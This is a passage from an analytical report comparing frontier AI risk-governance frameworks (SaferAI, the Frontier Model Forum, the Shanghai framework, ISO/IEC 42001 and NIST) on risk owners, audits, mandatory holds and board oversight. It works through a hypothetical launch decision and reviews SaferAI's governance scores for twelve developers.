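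To answer the second question, developers combine the capability results with how well they expect the safeguards to work and how resilient society is. The report does not identify who inside a company makes this judgement or who approves the thresholds. The judgement matters a lot because, as the Forum notes, estimates of frontier AI risk are more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, and the available numbers often come from experts. If the company set an 80% target for the filters, as in SaferAI's scheme, everyone could at least see when it had missed the target.

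The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) addresses the example company's problem. Several members' thresholds depend on whether a model gives attackers "significant" or "meaningful" help, and the Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what that means. It advises them to weigh several evaluations together because one test is unlikely to be enough, but adds that it is still unclear which combination of evidence would show that a model has crossed a threshold. The head of security and a sceptical colleague could therefore disagree in good faith about the same scores. The report mentions that company frameworks include governance provisions, but it has no section on them and does not explain who resolves such a disagreement.

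It is firmer about checking safeguards, saying that developers "must verify" that safeguards reduce risk to an acceptable level under realistic conditions. The Forum warns that internal testers know the system well but may have blind spots because of organisational bias. It sees advantages in outside specialists who have tested models at several firms, but does not make outside testing a condition of release. The Forum's companion report, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), catalogues the safeguards.

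Competitors can also affect the standard a developer applies. Many developers count only a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum recognises that a series of small additions can produce "risk creep", the same problem that Tse and colleagues raise for open-weight models. The Forum reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similar model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

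Those limits are real, but a company would be deciding whether it met them just after a competitor had launched, when it would be most tempted to say yes. The survey does not cover who should make that decision. More broadly, the Forum holds that society's acceptance of frontier risk calls for public debate and "appropriate governance structures", but it does not describe those structures.

### How independent an outside assessor must be

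The Forum covers outside review in a separate report, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outside assessors can confirm a developer's own assessment, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum states that this work complements but does not replace corporate governance.

The review that bears most directly on a release decision is what the Forum calls a holistic review. Reviewers follow the developer's reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe, and look for weak steps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. To do this, they need the company's thresholds and its criteria for accepting risk. A reviewer at the example company might find that the claim "the filters hold" rests entirely on tests by people with no experience of attacking such systems. The Forum cautions that documents show how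 a company intends its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work under stress.

The report treats independence mainly as a matter of judgement and method. Assessors who repeat a developer's tests must be independent of the development process, and those who review the developer's reasoning need enough independence to challenge its assumptions. The report sets no test of financial independence, such as a rule against assessors who depend on one developer for most of their income, and it leaves sustainable funding for assessors to future work. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep their work goes.

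Open-ended assessments, a type of review in which assessors choose their own methods, can use a company's own employees as assessors if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams running the capability and safeguard assessments. The Forum does not define "sufficiently", so the phrase could cover staff in a separate division that reports to the board or colleagues who work in the office next to those teams.

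The Frontier Model Forum says that good assessments produce recommendations that can inform the developer's decisions. Its report does not say that the developer must respond to them, and it gives the assessor no route to the directors. The report also excludes broader AI auditing, so it does not cover checks on whether managers followed the company's framework. The Forum says that the report describes current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards", and that members often differ in what they want from outside assessment.

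### Governance publications in 2026

When the Frontier Model Forum introduced its technical reports in April 2025, it defined risk governance as the organisational structures and processes that keep a framework working, including third-party assessment. It then announced reports on thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessment, but did not devote one to internal structure.

The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its 2024 brief that later briefs "will elaborate" on governance mechanisms, but on its page about the workstream it says only that publications "may include" them. Its list of publications, with entries up to 31 July 2026, still has no title on internal governance.

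The most useful 2026 text is the Frontier Model Forum's May brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It recommends designated personnel and clear protocols for responding to incidents, and observes that organisations with tested escalation procedures cope better than those that improvise. It addresses this recommendation to "institutions", which seems to include both the developers that report incidents and the authorities that receive the reports. The developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead the response.

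This advice would help if criminals got past the example company's filters after launch, but not necessarily if someone breached the company's own framework. A manager who skipped a required test, with no harm done, would have broken the framework without causing an incident. The brief also states no end point for escalation, so the matter might never reach the directors.

### Four arrangements the Forum does not ask for

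The two briefs and the reports on capability assessment, thresholds, outside assessment and cyber risk do not call for a developer to name an owner for each risk. The designated decision-makers accept residual risk at a single point in time, but an owner has to keep the filters working afterwards.

The same texts do not recommend an internal audit function or a board risk committee, and they set no schedule or trigger for informing directors. The example company could follow all of the Forum's advice, and its board could still learn only after the launch that the model had passed a warning level.

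They also do not call for a particular person or office to have the power to stop a release. The capability report comes close, since its decision-makers can refuse deployment, but the company does not have to identify them publicly or place them outside the product business.

### Whether industry funding explains the gaps

Developers fund and govern the Frontier Model Forum, so it has an obvious reason to recommend what they already do. The Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) also lists philanthropic supporters of the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme that the Forum now manages. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, also backs SaferAI. But their money pays for research grants, not for guidance on how members should govern themselves.

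The texts fit the objection fairly well. The Forum based its 2024 brief partly on members' frameworks and defended its firmest commitment by noting that every existing framework included it. The Forum leaves out internal audit, which is also rare in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of twelve developers a zero on it. On incident reporting, the Forum wants narrow definitions, written with input from the companies that would have to report, and deadlines that allow time for analysis. There are good reasons for these requests, since too many trivial reports could hide the serious ones, but a company that disliked reporting would ask for the same things.

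None of this shows that members vetoed stronger advice. The Forum records practices that only some developers follow, such as preregistration and the use of methodology reviewers, and a member that doesn't follow them could feel some pressure to adopt them.

One can argue in the Forum's defence that rules are more useful if companies follow them, and that a developer that fears losing ground to competitors will accept a restraint more readily when they have accepted it too. The members' March 2025 agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities gives this argument some support. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, though it is reporting on its own project. The agreement does not cover governance failures, such as a launch that went ahead over the risk team's objection.

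The other argument in its defence is that companies differ too much for one structure to suit them all. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to large listed groups whose boards already have audit committees, while Anthropic has a separate trust that helps oversee it. A committee that works well at one company might duplicate an existing body at another. The Frontier Model Forum therefore lets developers adapt its organisational advice to their own circumstances.

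This is a good reason not to prescribe an organisation chart, but it does not justify leaving out who holds which powers. The Frontier Model Forum argues that common practice should set consistent expectations and allow meaningful comparisons between companies. Outsiders cannot compare two frameworks if one company describes its oversight in detail and the other decides that doing so is not "appropriate". The Forum could ask every member to state who can order a pause, who can lift it and when the board must hear about it. A listed company and a start-up would give different answers, but neither would have to reorganise to answer.

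## Which requirements go beyond the two baselines

Three of the ten governance requirements in the table below appear in neither baseline: a named owner for each risk, a management committee for risk decisions, and a direct line from internal audit to the board. ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework covers at least part of the other seven, though often only in optional guidance.

The last column classes each requirement as (a) already in the baseline's binding clauses or core outcomes, (b) only in its supporting guidance, or (c) in neither. Some get two classes because only part of the requirement is new. The column for Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI follows Tse and colleagues' account of Framework 2.0. That account lists the internal bodies without describing their powers, so "not stated" in that column is weaker evidence of absence than "no" elsewhere.

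| Requirement | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | SaferAI | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Frontier Model Forum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An owner per risk | No, but someone answers for each AI objective | Playbook: teams for high-priority risks | Yes, as best practice | Accountability lines; owners not stated | No | (c) |
| A risk officer who owns no risks | No | Playbook: independent challenge, with no bar on owning risks | Yes ("should") | Not stated | No, but some firms separate assessors from decision-makers | (b); the bar on owning risks is (c) |
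| A management risk committee | No | No | Yes, as best practice | Yes; powers not stated | No | (c) |
| Internal audit | Yes ("shall") | Playbook: one option among several | Describes internal audit, outside audit or both | Recommended in the open-weight companion | No | (a); part of the scope is (c) |
| Audit's line to the board | No; results go to "relevant managers" | No | Yes, as a description | Not stated | No | (c) |
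| A board risk committee | No | Playbook: a possibility | Describes one as typical | Not stated | No | (b) |
| A go/no-go protocol | Annex B: release criteria and approvals | Core: a determination; Playbook: approval policies | Yes ("should") | Authorisation in the yellow zone | Describes designated decision-makers | (a) for a decision, (b) for its rules |
| A mandatory hold | No | Introductory text: stop while risk is unacceptable | Yes ("must") | Suspension or restriction in the red zone | "Appropriate action", such as a pause | (b); the fixed trigger is (c) |
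| Escalation | Annex B: staff concerns go to management | Playbook: internal and external paths | Yes ("should"), when risk levels change | Not stated | For incidents | (b); the trigger is (c) |
| Outside audit | Only for certification | Core: an alternative to internal experts | Yes ("should") for test protocols and security levels | Recommended in the open-weight companion | Optional | (b); for security levels, (c) |

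### Named owners and management committees

The closest equivalents to a risk owner in the baselines are the person responsible for each AI objective under clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 and the teams that NIST suggests identifying to respond to high-priority risks. A company that set an objective for each catastrophic risk would have something like risk owners, but neither document requires or recommends this.

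The risk owner still seems to belong in class (c), though one could reasonably object that the idea isn't new. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, already advises companies to identify risk owners, meaning people with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. However, it is two documents away from anything a certifier checks. ISO/IEC 42001 mentions ISO/IEC 23894 in its supporting text, and ISO/IEC 23894 in turn applies ISO 31000 to AI. ISO 31000 also improves on SaferAI's proposal by giving risk owners authority as well as accountability, while SaferAI's paper gives them no stated powers.

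The management committee is probably the least important of the three new items. SaferAI's paper and Tse and colleagues' summary of the Shanghai framework both include one, but neither has rules on its membership or on recording dissent. A committee can even weaken named ownership. If six managers approve a launch together, each can fairly claim that the decision was not theirs. NIST's core outcome, under which executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk, might make it clearer who is responsible without a committee.

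### Internal audit and its scope

ISO/IEC 42001 already requires internal audits. On a first reading, the frontier guidance adds only a reporting line from the auditors to the board and a wider audit scope.

The reporting line to the board appears to be new. NIST describes the three lines model, in which internal audit usually reports to directors, but offers it only as one option and does not specify where the third line reports. Of the three frontier publishers, only SaferAI clearly includes a reporting line to the board, so the requirement is not shared across their frameworks.

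The scope is harder to classify because ISO/IEC 42001 auditors can examine frontier safeguards if the company has written rules about them. Under clause 9.2, auditors check whether the company conforms to the standard and to its own rules. If a developer's management system included a rule that filters must stop 80% of attacks, launching with filters that stop only 60% would be an audit finding.

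Under SaferAI's framework, internal auditors may investigate any process in the organisation, while an audit under ISO/IEC 42001 covers only the part of the company that management chose to include. The auditors also test whether the safeguards and the risk framework are sufficient. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves this question to top management in the periodic management review, so the new requirement is that someone independent answer it.

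ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter, however, about requiring internal audit. Campos and colleagues write that internal auditors "and/or" external auditors carry out audits, so a developer could rely on an outside firm alone. They specify a reporting line to the board only for internal audit, so that developer would have no stated line to the board from anyone who checks its risk management.

### Separating the adviser from the decider

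NIST's core outcomes include executive responsibility. SaferAI also separates the people who advise on risk from those who decide, but NIST's Playbook already contains this separation in its passage on effective challenge by experts. Independent advice therefore belongs in class (b), even though that passage is optional.

Neither baseline document calls for a senior executive who runs the risk process and may not own any risk. NIST mentions an officer with the authority and budget to make AI systems perform adequately, but that officer could own every risk in the company. Campos and colleagues rule this out. The restriction they add is fairly small on paper, but it could matter a good deal in a company where the same executive would otherwise build the safeguards and judge them.

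*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management accountable for managing risk and oversight bodies accountable for overseeing it. This distinction is a precedent for having a board oversee the chief executive, but it does not support having a separate chief risk officer, because that officer is part of management.

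The Frontier Model Forum describes another split, between the people who assess a model and the people who act on the results. An assessor who reports an accurate test score has done her job, even if the decision-maker draws a reckless conclusion from it. Of the five documents, only SaferAI's proposal and NIST's Playbook clearly describe people whose job is to challenge the decision itself.

### Holds, protocols and escalation

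NIST's framework contains advice similar to the mandatory hold, which looks like SaferAI's most original requirement. The framework's introductory part advises that development and deployment should stop safely when a system presents catastrophic risks, until the organisation can manage them. ISO/IEC 42001 has nothing like the hold. NIST's advice is not a core outcome, so it belongs in class (b).

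SaferAI goes beyond NIST's advice by using paired thresholds to define in advance when a risk becomes unacceptable and triggers a hold. Under NIST's advice, someone has to make that judgment at the time. SaferAI's thresholds also set a measurable condition for ending the hold.

The NIST baseline is more specific about go/no-go protocols than SaferAI's proposal. NIST suggests minimum thresholds and conditional approvals, while Campos and colleagues ask for clear protocols without suggesting what to put in them.

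SaferAI's escalation process starts when the level of risk changes, a trigger that appears to be new. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST Playbook covers giving employees a safe way to raise concerns. Under SaferAI's process, a bad test result should reach senior managers even if no employee is worried enough to report it. However, SaferAI sets no time limit, and a slow process may be little better than none in the last two weeks before a launch.

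The board committee barely adds to the two baselines, because SaferAI's paper only describes the practice and NIST already mentions it. The paper does, however, call board oversight in general necessary.

The last contested requirement is outside audit. Campos and colleagues add that if a developer measures its protection against theft by security levels, outsiders should audit those levels before anyone treats them as valid. They mention this only briefly, in their section on thresholds, but it could decide a dispute about a launch.

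### One launch decision under all five documents

Campos and colleagues illustrate their thresholds with a fictional rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (The printed rule says "below $500M", evidently a slip for "above".) Security levels, a scale from Nevo and colleagues (2024), describe how hard it is to steal a model. Level 2 should keep out opportunistic professional attackers, and level 3 should also keep out organised criminal groups and disloyal insiders.

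Suppose the example company's model scores 63% two weeks before launch, while its security is at level 2. A frontier model of late 2026 would probably score much higher, but the example holds for any threshold.

Cybench has 40 challenges, so the model has solved 25, one more than the threshold of 24. SaferAI's approach requires tests to aim for an upper bound on what the model can do, so doubts about the score are a reason to suspect that the model is more capable than it looks. The company therefore can't dismiss the result by arguing that one challenge is within the margin of error.

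The safeguard in this rule protects against theft, and the model's weights are on the company's servers whether or not the model launches. Cancelling the launch would prevent misuse by customers, but criminals could still steal the weights. The company would have to isolate them, delete them or raise its security, and raising security could take far longer than two weeks. Under SaferAI's rule, the company should have reached level 3 security as soon as the model reached 60%, perhaps midway through training, so a company that learned of the problem two weeks before launch had probably neglected its planning.

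#### Who must hear about the score

Under SaferAI's proposal, the escalation process should quickly bring the news to senior managers, and the risk register, which all employees can consult, could show the score beside the missing security level. The central risk function prepares information for the board but is not required to do so before the launch. The developer must also commit to sharing test results with "relevant stakeholders", a phrase vague enough to exclude both the regulator and the customers.

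Under ISO/IEC 42001, "designated management" must know about the risk, because they have to approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. Top management might not learn of it until the next management review, and nobody has to tell the board. NIST's framework calls for documented lines of communication, so the score would go to whoever the company had listed. Executives who take responsibility for the decision should presumably see it too, but none of the framework's outcomes requires anyone to send it to the directors.

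In the arrangement the Frontier Model Forum describes, assessors give their results to designated decision-makers. Its 2024 *Issue Brief* also suggests that firms might publish a report confirming that a safeguard has brought a model up to standard. The example company could not honestly publish that report while its security was at level 2. The brief does not ask it to report that the model falls short, so readers would have to notice that a report was missing.

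The Shanghai framework would require the company to classify the model first as green, yellow or red. The zone depends on the deployment environment and the likely attackers, not just on a single score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* described cyber risk as manageable "under current deployment conditions" for the models it tested in 2025, but theft would change those conditions at once. A model might be green while the company controls access to it and yellow or red in the hands of a criminal group, so whoever assigns the zone should take the weak security into account. Tse and colleagues' summary does not show whom that person must inform.

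None of the five documents, as far as their published accounts go, requires that directors hear about the score before the launch.

#### Who may object

SaferAI is the clearest about who should challenge the managers' decision, assigning that task to the chief risk officer and her team. Any employee can also report a concern anonymously, and auditors can investigate, though probably not within two weeks. A level doesn't count until an outsider has checked it, so if the head of security announced after ten days of hurried work that the company had reached level 3, the risk officer could object that the outside audit was still missing.

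A company that followed NIST's Playbook closely would have experts with enough authority to change the decision, which is more authority than SaferAI's framework gives the risk officer. A company that followed only NIST's core outcomes would involve internal experts or independent assessors in testing, but they might confirm the 63% and have no say in what happens next. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't assign anyone the job of objecting, but an engineer could use its control on reporting concerns to complain that the weights are poorly protected, and the guidance in Annex B calls for staff with the power to investigate.

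The Forum's methodology reviewers could ask whether the testers gave the model enough attempts at each challenge, but they have no stated role in the launch decision. Under the Shanghai framework, a review board might object, depending on who sits on it and what it is allowed to review.

Even where someone may object to a launch, no document requires the decision-maker to answer the objection first, so the head of security could receive a detailed objection and launch the next day without replying.

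#### Who can stop the launch

Under SaferAI's rule, development must stop until the company meets the requirement, because the score is above 60% and security is below level 3. The paper does not specify who declares the hold or confirms that it is over, although both are presumably tasks for senior management.

The managers could also get around the rule without changing the total risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities. Suppose the company tolerates a 2% yearly chance of damage on this scale, with 1% for cyberattacks and 1% for biological misuse. It estimates that keeping the model at security level 2 creates a cyber risk of 1.5%. If biological risk is only 0.4%, managers could move half a percentage point from the biological budget to the cyber budget. Both risks would then fit, and level 2 would be enough.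 Campos and colleagues say experts should guide the division of the budget, but they do not require anyone outside management to approve a late change.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the answer depends on the risk criteria the company had already written. If they made any yearly chance above 1% unacceptable, the designated manager could not approve the launch without contradicting them. If the manager approved it anyway, an auditor might later record that the company had not followed its own rules, but the model would already be in use. If the criteria were vaguer, the manager could accept the risk.

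NIST's framework works similarly. If the company had adopted the 1% limit as its tolerance, a launch at level 2 would conflict with the outcome requiring remaining risk to be within tolerance. The advice to stop would also apply if the company judged the risk catastrophic. Executives would be answerable for ignoring the outcome or the advice, but NIST does not identify anyone who could overrule them.

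In the yellow zone of the Shanghai framework, the person who authorises deployment could refuse. In the red zone, the company would have to suspend or restrict the model. Suspending deployment alone would satisfy Version 1.0, but in this case that would not address the stolen-weights problem. The Forum's brief has the same weakness, because a developer could cancel its launch, keep improving the model on poorly protected servers and still claim to have paused. Under the Forum's later report, designated decision-makers can halt both training and release, if the company has appointed them as the report describes.

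If the company planned to publish the weights, level 3's protection against theft would become pointless on release, because anyone could download them. Read strictly, SaferAI's rule would then prohibit publishing any model above 60%. Tse and colleagues are less strict, since they allow staged release in the yellow zone. They also want developers to report the wider uncertainty in risk estimates for open-weight models, because an estimate of "1%, but possibly 4%" would tell a director much more than "1%".

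### How standards and company frameworks fit together

In their 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues compare the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general standards on risk and safety. They conclude that the two complement each other. The company frameworks contain concrete thresholds and rules for when to test a model more deeply, and some also provide for outside testing and incident reporting. The standards are better at assigning responsibilities, justifying the criteria for acceptable risk and checking whether the whole system is adequate. Campos and two other SaferAI staff are among the memo's 23 authors, so its agreement with SaferAI's approach is not independent support for that approach.

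Resources are one area where the standards are clearly stronger. They stress that a company must give its staff enough means to manage risk, which most company frameworks leave vague or omit. At the example company, the head of security cannot get from level 2 to level 3 without money and engineers, even if she is clearly listed as the owner in the register. SaferAI's register at least suggests an action plan that lists resources, but the passages on governance do not entitle her to any.

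The standards also separate decisions that companies tend to merge. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards generally, an organisation evaluates risk both before and after it applies safeguards. At the example company, managers would first use the 63% score to make a decision about security. They would evaluate the remaining risk and decide about the launch only after security had improved. Ziosi and colleagues found this distinction in some company frameworks, including Microsoft's, but describe it as less common there than in the standards.

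The general standards also have gaps. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly cover incident reporting, and that risk management standards rarely include third-party testing. They also found little guidance on how to allocate responsibility in different corporate structures. The Forum argues that companies differ too much for one arrangement, but those differences could equally be a reason to write guidance for both a start-up and a division of a large group.

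Among other things, the memo recommends that future standards:

- list the possible decisions in advance, such as proceeding, strengthening safeguards, stopping development or withholding release;
- specify who takes part in evaluating risk and how outside experts influence the final decision;
- provide protected reporting channels, with formal escalation for serious cases.

These recommendations would fill several of the gaps in the launch case but would not settle who prevails when the participants disagree. The memo sets ISO/IEC 42001 aside because it covers an organisation's processes in general, with risk management as only one part. The memo's findings on the other standards may therefore not apply to it. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 does have a control on reporting concerns.

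A later paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), is more sceptical about the fit. It says that existing AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address narrow AI systems, which perform a limited range of tasks. It also says that some emerging practices at frontier developers may undermine established risk management. Staff of SaferAI and Concordia AI co-wrote the paper, though it notes that authorship does not imply agreement with all of it.

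The paper sorts unsolved problems by cause: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or poor implementation of something people already agree on. In the launch case, nobody can yet show rigorously that level 3 security keeps the yearly risk below 1% for a model that scores 60%, which is a scientific problem. Deciding who may order a hold is a different kind of problem and requires no new science. Companies in other industries routinely assign such powers, so a developer has little reason to wait for better risk estimates before doing the same.

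To keep its scope manageable, the 2026 paper leaves out most of what other proposals call risk governance. It warns that a short list of problems in an area does not mean the area is well developed. The omission is therefore not evidence that existing standards have settled the governance questions.

The paper also notes that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harm, while Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO 31000, a company could count a late launch as a risk and weigh it against the theft of its model. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51, and for similar reasons they exclude responses that do not reduce harm, such as accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else. Insurance against a $500 million claim might protect the example company's finances, but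 it would not make the hospitals and businesses that criminals attacked with its model any safer.

### Whether the general standards already suffice

Most of the requirements in the table can be assembled from the general standards. ISO 31000 includes risk owners, and NIST's Playbook includes a board committee and experts with the authority to change a decision. NIST's profile for generative AI adds a plan for halting development. ISO/IEC 42001 adds internal audits and, for companies that want a certificate, regular external audits. A developer that seriously adopted all of this would probably govern its risks better than one that followed only the Forum's brief.

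SaferAI's proposal, the Shanghai framework and the Forum's publications are all voluntary, as is the baseline guidance. The baseline has stronger enforcement, since a company can lose its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The useful provisions are spread over several documents, and most are optional, so a company can choose which to adopt. It could use red-teaming in place of a second line of defense, leave its board out and set its risk tolerance after the tests, and still truthfully say it uses NIST's framework and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An outsider could not distinguish it from a company that adopted everything. SaferAI's proposal is also optional, but a developer that says it follows the proposal is making a more specific claim, which a critic can check against the 60% score and the missing security level.

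The general standards also depend heavily on the company's own criteria, and they do not require the company to set those criteria before it sees the results. In the launch case, this difference matters most. A company that had followed every suggestion in the baseline might well have a 1% limit, a halting plan and capable people to discuss both. It would still have to work out in the last two weeks whether 63% and level 2 exceed the limit, and the people working it out would know the launch date. With SaferAI's paired thresholds, the company would have done that work months earlier.

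The general standards therefore cover most of the ideas in the three frameworks, but not the timing. No combination of the baseline texts clearly gives auditors a reporting line to the board, either. Both requirements could be added without a new framework, as suggested actions in NIST's Playbook alongside those on maximum tolerances and audit roles.

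## How far developers and lawmakers have adopted the requirements

Most developers' published frameworks contain few of the governance arrangements that SaferAI proposes. SaferAI turned its proposal into a scorecard and applied it to the frameworks of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The median governance score was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic.

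These twelve were the only companies that had published a framework. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. When SaferAI did its scoring, the companies that had promised a framework but not published one included Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), which later co-published the open-weight companion to the Shanghai framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither promised nor published one. The scores therefore provide almost no information about Chinese developers, the most likely users of the Shanghai framework.

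### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The scorecard has 65 weighted criteria in four areas that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing them. Each criterion gets one of seven scores from 0% to 100%. A framework that does not mention the subject gets 0%, one with sparse details gets 25%, and one with a structured approach but important gaps gets 50%. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will".

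Anthropic scored 49% on governance. This is a weighted average of its scores in six areas, with weights in parentheses: 44% on decision-making (25%), 39% on advice and challenge (20%), 50% on audit (20%), 50% on oversight (20%), 63% on culture (10%) and 72% on transparency (5%).

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance, which is 55 points above the median and the largest such gap of the four areas. On risk analysis it would score only 39%, against a median of 17%. SaferAI suggests that companies have yet to adopt governance practices that banks and airlines have used for decades, while the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. That seems right, although the 75% describes a hypothetical company combining one firm's risk committee, another's risk officer and a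 third's advisory group, and nobody has shown that these would work together.

The table gives the results for the requirements compared earlier, with medians calculated from SaferAI's scores.

| Requirement | Highest score | Median | Companies with 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | 10% | 4 |
| Management risk committee | G42, 90% | 0% | 9 |
| Go/no-go protocol | Six companies, 75% | 62.5% | 0 |
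| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | 0% | 8 |
| People who can challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Central risk function | NVIDIA, 50% | 0% | 9 |
| Risk reports to management and the board | OpenAI and Anthropic, 75% | 25% | 2 |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | 0% | 7 |
| Outside audit | G42, 90% | 10% | 1 |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | 0% | 7 |

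### Who decides, and who can object

Companies did best on go/no-go protocols, probably because a safety framework has little point if it doesn't explain how the company decides whether to launch a model. Amazon's protocol is fairly typical of the better ones. The team that tests a model reports any result above a threshold to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the planned safeguards and must approve them before deployment. Under this protocol, the head of security in the example company would hear that the model had become good at exploiting software flaws, but the directors might not, because Amazon's framework does not list them among the recipients.

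Far fewer companies name risk owners. Microsoft scored well because it delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives. Under SaferAI's criterion, a framework should ideally identify the ultimate owner of each risk, but it also gets credit for designating executives in general. Four companies, including Google DeepMind, scored zero.

Only G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, has a dedicated management committee for risk. The members of its Frontier AI Governance Board are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. None of the four appears to run a product, which should reduce the pressure to launch. But SaferAI also gave G42 half marks for challenge because of the same committee. If the committee makes the decisions, its members can hardly challenge them independently.

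OpenAI keeps the two roles further apart. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders. SaferAI gave the group 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% for challenge, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without involving it. The example company's risk team would be in a similar position if the chief executive could leave it out of the meeting.

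OpenAI's board has stronger powers. According to the company's Preparedness Framework, the safety framework that SaferAI scored, a board committee on safety and security can review decisions and demand information from management, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. That last power goes further than SaferAI's proposal, which leaves open whether directors can overturn a launch. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives the final decision to its board or risk management committee. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on board committees.

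The value of an audit depends on what the auditor examines. Microsoft subjects its framework to independent internal audit, but SaferAI could not tell whether the auditors assess AI risks and safeguards or only check that staff followed procedure. G42 promises internal and yearly external audits of compliance. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.

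### Why Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is hard to classify

Anthropic scored 75% for its executive risk officer, although the role only partly fits SaferAI's proposal. Much of the job is that of an adviser who looks after the risk process. The officer oversees how the company carries out its policy, makes sure the work has enough resources and handles reports of violations. But the officer also approves decisions to train or deploy models and makes the final determination with the chief executive.

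One could read this as a second-line role with a veto. When the chief executive wants to launch, an officer whose main job is safety must also agree. Another reading is that the officer is one of two people who decide on the launch and share responsibility for it, which SaferAI's proposal rules out for an adviser.

The role remains largely the same in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. The officer's duties include making judgement calls on what the policy means. The policy does not specify who appoints or can remove the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If both must consent to a launch, the officer can block it, but that veto is much weaker if the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses.

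Anthropic has dealt with one consequence of combining these jobs. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, anonymous reports of rule-breaking went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, although the company promised a route to the board for complaints about the officer's conduct. Under version 3.4, staff can choose between several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Recipients of any report about the officer must include a director.

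### What the scores can and cannot show

SaferAI scored documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions. The next version replaced them with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and Google DeepMind's score fell. If the councils still meet, the lower score understates the company's safety governance, but outsiders can no longer tell whether they do, which weakens accountability.

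The scores also depend mainly on whether a framework describes a process, and much less on how good the process is. A company could appoint incompetent auditors and still score well for having them.

Some scores are debatable even by SaferAI's own criteria. Amazon received 50% for outside audit because it hires specialists to attack its models, but this tests the models rather than the company's management. NVIDIA received 50% for challenge partly because it interviews engineering teams about potential threats. These interviews are a sensible way to gather information, but they don't make anyone responsible for questioning decisions. SaferAI had one researcher score governance and two others review the results, and it published its reasons for every score so readers can check them.

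A bigger limitation is that SaferAI scores companies against its own criteria. A company that controls risk well through some other structure loses points for not having a chief risk officer. SaferAI describes its criteria as aspirational, and a low score is strong evidence only that a company has not adopted SaferAI's proposal. SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came second on governance with 38%. A framework written with SaferAI's help was unlikely to score badly on SaferAI's criteria.

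The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, ranks developers in a partly different order in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which also covers matters such as safety research. Anthropic again came first, in every area the index covers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also in the top three. On SaferAI's governance criteria, by contrast, Google DeepMind scored 12%, third from the bottom. Anthropic's lead therefore looks fairly robust, while Google DeepMind's position depends heavily on whether one grades its framework or its wider safety work.

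### What later company texts changed

SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework before the company rewrote it in February 2026. The rewrite affected how the framework handles the most demanding requirement in SaferAI's proposal, that development must stop when safeguards fall short. Even before the change, no company scored above 50% on that requirement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score, but each had some weakness. For example, xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down.

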